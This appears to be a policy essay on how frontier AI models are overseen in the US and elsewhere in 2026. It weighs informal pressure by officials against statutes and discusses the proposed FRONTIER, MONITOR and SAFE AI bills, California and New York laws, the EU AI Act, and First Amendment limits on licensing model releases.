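The OCC's one-page reversal would probably have met the *Fox* test, since it acknowledged the change and gave reasons, and nobody had obviously relied on the permission requirement. An AI advisory would be better protected if it gave companies a benefit, such as a clearance certificate that qualified them for public contracts. A developer that had spent millions on tests to earn the certificate could argue that officials had to consider its investment before abolishing the scheme. Even then, the court would be protecting the developer's benefit rather than the public's interest in having models tested.

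### What outlasts the measure

Some voluntary measures have survived changes of government. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) contrasts two from the Obama years, one of which is the Cybersecurity Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2014 after an executive order, and Congress gave NIST a role in maintaining it the same year. In 2016 federal auditors reorganised their security checks around the framework's categories. In 2017 Trump required agencies to use it, with the White House budget office reviewing their plans. Ohio, Utah and other states later gave organisations that follow recognised security standards a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

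The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights had no such path. The Obama administration announced it in 2012 as voluntary principles that it hoped to turn into law. Industry said the administration's 2015 draft bill would burden innovation, while privacy groups said it had loopholes and protected people less than some state laws did. Liu attributes the difference to the government's leverage. It could use audits and budgets to change how its own agencies and contractors behaved, but it had no comparable power over companies that collected people's data.

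Liu thinks the government could repeat the cybersecurity approach with AI because it buys so much of the technology. That is plausible for testing standards, which a department could write into its contracts, but less convincing for pre-deployment approval. The Cybersecurity Framework gave companies a useful method and did not involve delaying products, so it may have survived as much because it was mild as because it had a place in federal budgets. It also remains voluntary for most private companies.

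Institutions can survive in a similar way. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST soon after Executive Order 14110. Trump's officials renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and moved its emphasis from safety towards security and competitiveness, but they kept its role in testing models. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 a year later. In Britain, Labour kept the Conservatives' AI Safety Institute after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both governments apparently still needed people who could examine a model, whatever they thought of their predecessors' policies.

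Trump also brought back the review of models before release when he signed Executive Order 14409, less than 17 months after revoking Biden's order. Both presidents wanted officials to know about powerful models before the public could use them. PPC Land describes this as coming "full circle" and calls the logic of the two orders structurally identical, but their methods differ more than that suggests. Biden required reports, including on models that might help someone build biological weapons. Trump made participation voluntary and limited the review to cyber capabilities, but he asked for access to the model itself, which Biden's reporting duty did not.

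The return of review also owed little to Biden's earlier order. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by PPC Land, attributes the change to the risks of new tools such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find serious flaws in widely used software alarmed officials in April 2026. A government with no interest in Biden's approach adopted a similar policy because the technology had changed. This offers some reassurance to supporters of informal oversight, because it suggests that a real danger will bring review back even after a hostile government has abolished it.

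A replacement advisory may not restore review in time. When Mythos Preview appeared, the federal duty to report had been gone for 15 months, and the White House did not finish its new framework until August. The gap mattered less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had testing agreements with the government, than for developers that had none.

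## What a statute would add, and the case for waiting

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, made the best-known defence of informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that in a fast-changing industry a regulator can sometimes do better by threatening companies than by making rules. Adam Thierer, who has criticised the 2026 review of AI models as arbitrary, co-wrote a 2018 article arguing that informal "soft law" was becoming the main way to govern new technologies.

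Wu used "threat" to mean a warning letter, speech or private meeting in which officials tell companies how to behave and hint at action if they don't. According to Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, a reply to Wu's essay, Wu left out ordinary guidelines and reports. India's 2024 advisory, which mentioned prosecution, is closer to a threat in this sense than CAISI's testing agreements are.

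In one of Wu's examples, FCC chairman Michael Powell gave a speech in 2004 telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". Madison River, a small telephone company, was soon accused of blocking internet calls. The FCC opened an investigation and quickly settled it for a $15,000 payment, although it had never turned Powell's principles into a rule.

Wu argued that when a technology is new, a threat lets officials steer companies now and change their minds later. Wu thought the alternatives were both bad, because a rule would rest on poor information, last a long time and attract lawsuits, and doing nothing would leave the public with no influence while the industry took shape. Wu limited this argument to periods of "high uncertainty" and thought informal methods were much harder to justify in settled industries.

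### The speed of the technology

Frontier AI fits the first part of Wu's argument well. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Bills can also become outdated before they pass. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July, used the same computing threshold as California's law, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were below it. The July version would have let a new official raise the threshold by rule, but raising it would not extend oversight to capable models that needed less computing.

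Brito calls the choice Wu poses between regulation and inaction a false dilemma. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or begin a rulemaking and end it if the rule proves unnecessary. The Administrative Procedure Act also allows emergency rules. The FCC opened an inquiry into Powell's principles three years after his speech, and Brito asks why it could not have done so at the start.

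This answer is incomplete for AI, because an agency needs a statute before it can make even an emergency rule, and no federal agency has general power over model releases. That gap is a reason for Congress to create the power, which it can do without settling the details that change fastest. Congress could decide who may stop a release and how a developer appeals, and leave thresholds and tests to agency rules.

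Wu's supporters can reply that delegated rules are slow too. The July bill allowed 180 days for three important sets of rules, while OpenAI went from previewing GPT-5.6 to releasing GPT-6 Astra in 69 days. Officials acting informally can set much shorter deadlines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

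Not everyone who points to the speed of AI reaches Wu's conclusion. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the chief executive of Fathom, a group that promotes independent testing, praised the FRONTIER Act and said that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". The act would have made developers answerable to outside verifiers without specifying every test in the statute.

### The danger of early mistakes

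Wu's next premise is that officials who know little about a new industry will write bad rules. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek on the limits of what planners can know. The computing threshold is a good example, since legislators have kept copying a number that no longer tracks capability.

Informal measures can also get stuck. Nathan Cortez, another law professor, answered Wu in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) with the history of medical software. The Food and Drug Administration published a draft policy in 1987 and revised it in 1989, but never completed it. The agency withdrew the draft in 2005, after software had spread through hospitals. Cortez suggested that agencies make binding rules with expiry dates, so that officials would have to reconsider them. Congress could put an expiry date on an AI statute too, although it often renews expiring laws without much thought.

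Wu and Brito disagree most sharply about whether agencies should act without facts. Wu thought private threats were especially useful when an agency does not know whether a company has broken the law, because a letter can simply stop the activity. In January 2010 the Federal Trade Commission warned 78 retailers that clothes they sold as bamboo might be rayon. Brito found no sign in the letter that the agency had evidence against them, and objected that officials without facts cannot know whether to intervene.

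Brito's argument is more convincing for clothes than for AI, because a shop can relabel a shirt or refund the buyer, but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Ignorance can therefore justify a short pause in a release, but not an open-ended one, because officials without a deadline have little reason to find out whether they were right.

### A few companies in constant contact

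Supporters of informal oversight also point out that few companies build frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of American laboratories at roughly five. Officials can talk to all of them in a day, explain concerns they would not want to publish, and learn things a company would leave out of a formal filing.

Law professor Lars Noah saw danger in this kind of relationship. His *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997) describes how agencies threaten a penalty or withhold a benefit to make a company agree to something they could not order directly. The company gives in because it needs the agency's goodwill, so no court examines the demand. Wu's abstract quotes Noah as calling threats an "intractable problem" because such wide discretion is hard to control.

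In 1995 Westinghouse promised to show three hours of educational children's programmes a week, which no FCC rule required, because it needed the FCC's consent to buy the CBS television network. The following year, after public comment, the FCC adopted a three-hour guideline for all stations. Wu's side could answer that the result was good for children and that informal pressure on one company had served as a trial for a general policy. But Westinghouse had no practical way to contest the demand, and the FCC could have used the same leverage for a worse purpose.

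Noah's criticism applies only when officials have something to withhold. A testing institute with no power over permits or contracts can ask for a model without coercing anyone. But the Commerce Department administers export controls, so the more the government relies on it to make informal requests, the more the criticism applies.

Brito's main case study is a toy company that sold Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets. He says the Consumer Product Safety Commission drove it out of business with threats. In 2012, before any judge had decided whether the magnets were defective, the commission's staff asked shops to stop selling them, and the company closed within months.

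Later events are less favourable to Brito. Children had been seriously injured by swallowing the magnets. The commission adopted a formal safety rule in 2014, but an appeals court struck it down in 2016 because the commission had not justified it properly. Reports of children swallowing magnets then increased, and the commission had no new rule until 2022. The company had been entitled to a hearing, but formal procedure also left children at risk for six years.

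### How long the temporary period lasts

Even if Wu is right about new industries, he needs a way to tell when the uncertainty has ended. Brito warns that agencies might otherwise use uncertainty as an excuse to ignore the Administrative Procedure Act altogether. Frontier developers have released steadily more capable models for years and expect to continue, so officials could keep calling the industry uncertain indefinitely.

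The "Internet Freedoms" are a poor example for Wu. Powell gave his speech in 2004, and the FCC was still losing court cases over its power to enforce similar principles in January 2025. The speech did help to stop one company from blocking calls, with very little effort. But it did not give the agency time to build a lasting legal basis, because only Congress could provide one, and Congress did not.

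Wu's argument therefore works best for measures that produce information. Officials learn something from a voluntary test even if they later turn out to lack any power over the model. The argument is much weaker for holding back a release, because the developer loses money immediately and may never learn what standard it failed.

### What a statute supplies

Without Congress, officials can fill some of the gaps in informal oversight. The White House could publish its August framework, set itself a deadline for each review and invite every developer to take part. But a later official could drop these improvements as easily as the framework itself. The power to refuse a release, penalties for ignoring a refusal and a dependable budget require legislation.

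The July version of the FRONTIER Act is a detailed example of what Congress could provide. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk also had to arise in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

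A statute can burden a developer far more than a telephone call does. The secretary could issue an order based on a preliminary determination, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Together, the two orders could stop a model for 135 days, about ten times as long as OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6.

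In return, the developer would know why the secretary had issued the order and how to get it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington. The secretary would have to send every order to Congress. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

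The bill would also have barred federal officials from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means. This might have discouraged another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, though an official could have tried to get around it by citing a different danger.

Equal treatment would come from published size thresholds. The heaviest duties would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body that assesses whether the developer adequately controls its risks. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the secretary. A company could tell from its own accounts whether these duties applied, rather than depending on an invitation to a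 White House meeting.

A statute can create a duty without guaranteeing the capacity to carry it out, because Congress normally provides the money in separate annual laws. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory testing that could not block a release and would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The effect of that requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

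### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress proposed two new bills in the first days of December 2026, shortly after Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
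| Main backers | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce |
| What officials could block | A model they find dangerous | Any advanced model they have not approved | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
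| Review of a decision | In the July version, a hearing and then a federal court | Ordinary court review of agency decisions, unless the bill changes it | Ordinary court review of agency decisions, unless the bill changes it |
| Start | In the July version, main rules due within 180 days | After Commerce sets up the licensing system | Emergency halts almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

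Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval for every release it covered. If officials did nothing, a developer would have to wait under the MONITOR Act but could release its model under the FRONTIER Act. A licensing system therefore protects the public better when officials are slow, but it also holds up the developer. Congress could limit the delay by setting a deadline after which approval was automatic, as it did for stablecoins in 2025.

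The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them, which matters if its most capable model never reaches the public. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

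The 18-month wait is a serious weakness. A law signed in January 2027 would not take full effect until mid-2028. The emergency power would cover part of the gap, but officials would have to use it before most of the testing system existed.

#### How the proposals changed during 2026

The bills also show that legislators can revise their ideas quickly. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. That draft would have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. The July bill would have overridden a narrower set of state rules. A Senate draft that Stan described in September combined a power to block unsafe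 models with a duty of care for AI companies, but it too would have overridden state laws. None of the three December proposals would replace stronger state laws.

Passing one of them will be much harder. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, had not formally joined the revised one by 4 December.

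### Developers and opponents of licensing

Some developers would prefer a statute to the present arrangements. Anthropic took two models offline in June after an export-control letter it could hardly challenge in court, and it has called for a statutory process. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models earlier in the debate. Both companies would gain from deadlines and a right of appeal. They can also afford the lawyers and testers a licence would require, but some smaller rivals cannot, so their support is not strong evidence that licensing would be good for everyone else.

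Opponents reject licensing even if Congress approves it. Their best argument is that officials will tend to refuse or delay models too often, however clear the criteria. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will face hearings and perhaps dismissal, but hardly anyone will notice if the same official delays a model that would have helped researchers find a drug.

Many opponents would regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper explains that supporters want developers to be free to experiment without licences or large numbers of technical standards. It also warns that rules on uses can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so. Every hospital, bank and school that used AI might have to comply, instead of a handful of developers.

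Regulating uses works well when the user is a company that the government can inspect and fine, but it is much less useful against a foreign criminal with a downloaded model. The opponents' argument about incentives is stronger, and it supports a narrow power to stop exceptional dangers rather than a licence requirement for every advanced model.

Compulsory transparency falls between licensing models and leaving them unregulated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that it is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Several legislatures have already chosen a similar approach.

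### Laws that leave the details to guidance

The federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models, but the EU, California and New York do, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes. Illinois has passed a similar law. None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a frontier model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
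|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
| Source of the details | The developer's own framework, which must address published standards | The developer's own framework, which must address published standards | A code of practice and Commission guidelines |
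| Approval before release | No | No | No |

Before the American laws passed, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after a dispute over liability and the bill's computing threshold. Later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to a separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) study. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would still have made the first judgement about whether a risk was unreasonable. New York's governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

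According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 legally requires large companies to do what they already claimed to do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if it fails to follow its own published framework or makes misleading statements about it, while a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks only embarrassment. The law also applies to competitors that never made the promise.

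The wording of such laws can change which risks they cover. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a single incident, while the Great American AI Act left out that condition. If a model helped five unconnected attackers kill ten people each, the federal draft would count 50 deaths together, while the state laws would count each attack separately.

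Europe has gone further in combining statute with guidance. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice explains how. Companies that sign the code agree to give the AI Office a safety report on a new model, normally by the time they release it in the EU. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

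This arrangement keeps much of the flexibility Wu wanted. Officials and experts can update the code without amending the Act, and companies know the duties behind it are binding. The arrangement also has an advantage over India's draft rule on advisories, because the European legislature approved both the duties and the role of the code. If the AI Office objects to a model, it still has to use its enforcement powers.

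### Free speech limits on licensing

A federal licence for AI models would face a First Amendment problem that no ordinary statute can remove. The amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes, and a developer that puts a model's weights online could argue that it is publishing.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction. It held that a state that licensed films had to either grant the licence quickly or go to court itself. The censor, not the exhibitor, had to prove that the film was unprotected, and a judge had to rule promptly.

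A similar dispute arose in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program but export rules required a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on his speech, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or adequate court review. The opinion is not binding, because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules.

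Model weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program. Other programmers could read his code and learn his ideas from it, but weights are billions of numbers that almost nobody can interpret directly. The government would also argue that it was regulating what a model can do rather than the content of its output. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to require permits for large events in its parks without all the safeguards in *Freedman*, because the permit rules did not depend on what speakers would say. The Court still required clear standards for officials and a way for applicants to go to court.

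Judges might also accept a stricter restraint to prevent a catastrophe. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, and dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. It could likewise drop a case over a dangerous model if another developer published a comparable one.

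A law is more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress includes the safeguards that courts look for. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included several, such as expiry dates, written reasons and a burden of proof on the government. However, it required the developer to ask for the hearing, whereas *Freedman* requires the censor to go to court. A licensing system like the MONITOR Act would be more vulnerable to challenge because it would restrain every advanced model, not only those that officials had found dangerous. The legal risk would be greatest if it covered models with downloadable weights, for which approval before release also matters most.

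### Weak enforcement

A statute can also have little effect if its fines are small or nobody enforces it. A developer with $5 billion in revenue could treat a single $1 million fine, 0.02 percent of that revenue, as a small business expense. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed fines of that size for each day of a violation, or $100 million after 100 days. That would be harder to ignore, but the Attorney General or a participating state would still have to bring the case.

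Officials who dislike a law can also leave its powers unused. The July bill allowed, but did not require, the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a dangerous model, and courts rarely force an agency to take enforcement action. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule by press release. Congress could reduce this risk by letting states bring cases, as the July bill did for some duties, or by requiring approval before a model is released, so that it could not be released if officials did nothing.

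### Postponement

Legislatures can delay their own laws before they take effect. The main recent example is the EU AI Act, whose duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The EU has since moved most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

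Colorado had done something similar on a smaller scale in 2025, when its legislature postponed the start of the state's AI law from February to June 2026. Delays like these put companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage to those that expected legislators to give way.

The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2026. The code of practice for those models had been ready for a year, while the standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished. Congress would face the same difficulty with any of the December bills as the EU did with high-risk systems, because developers could not comply until the Commerce Department had written its rules and found enough qualified people to test the models.
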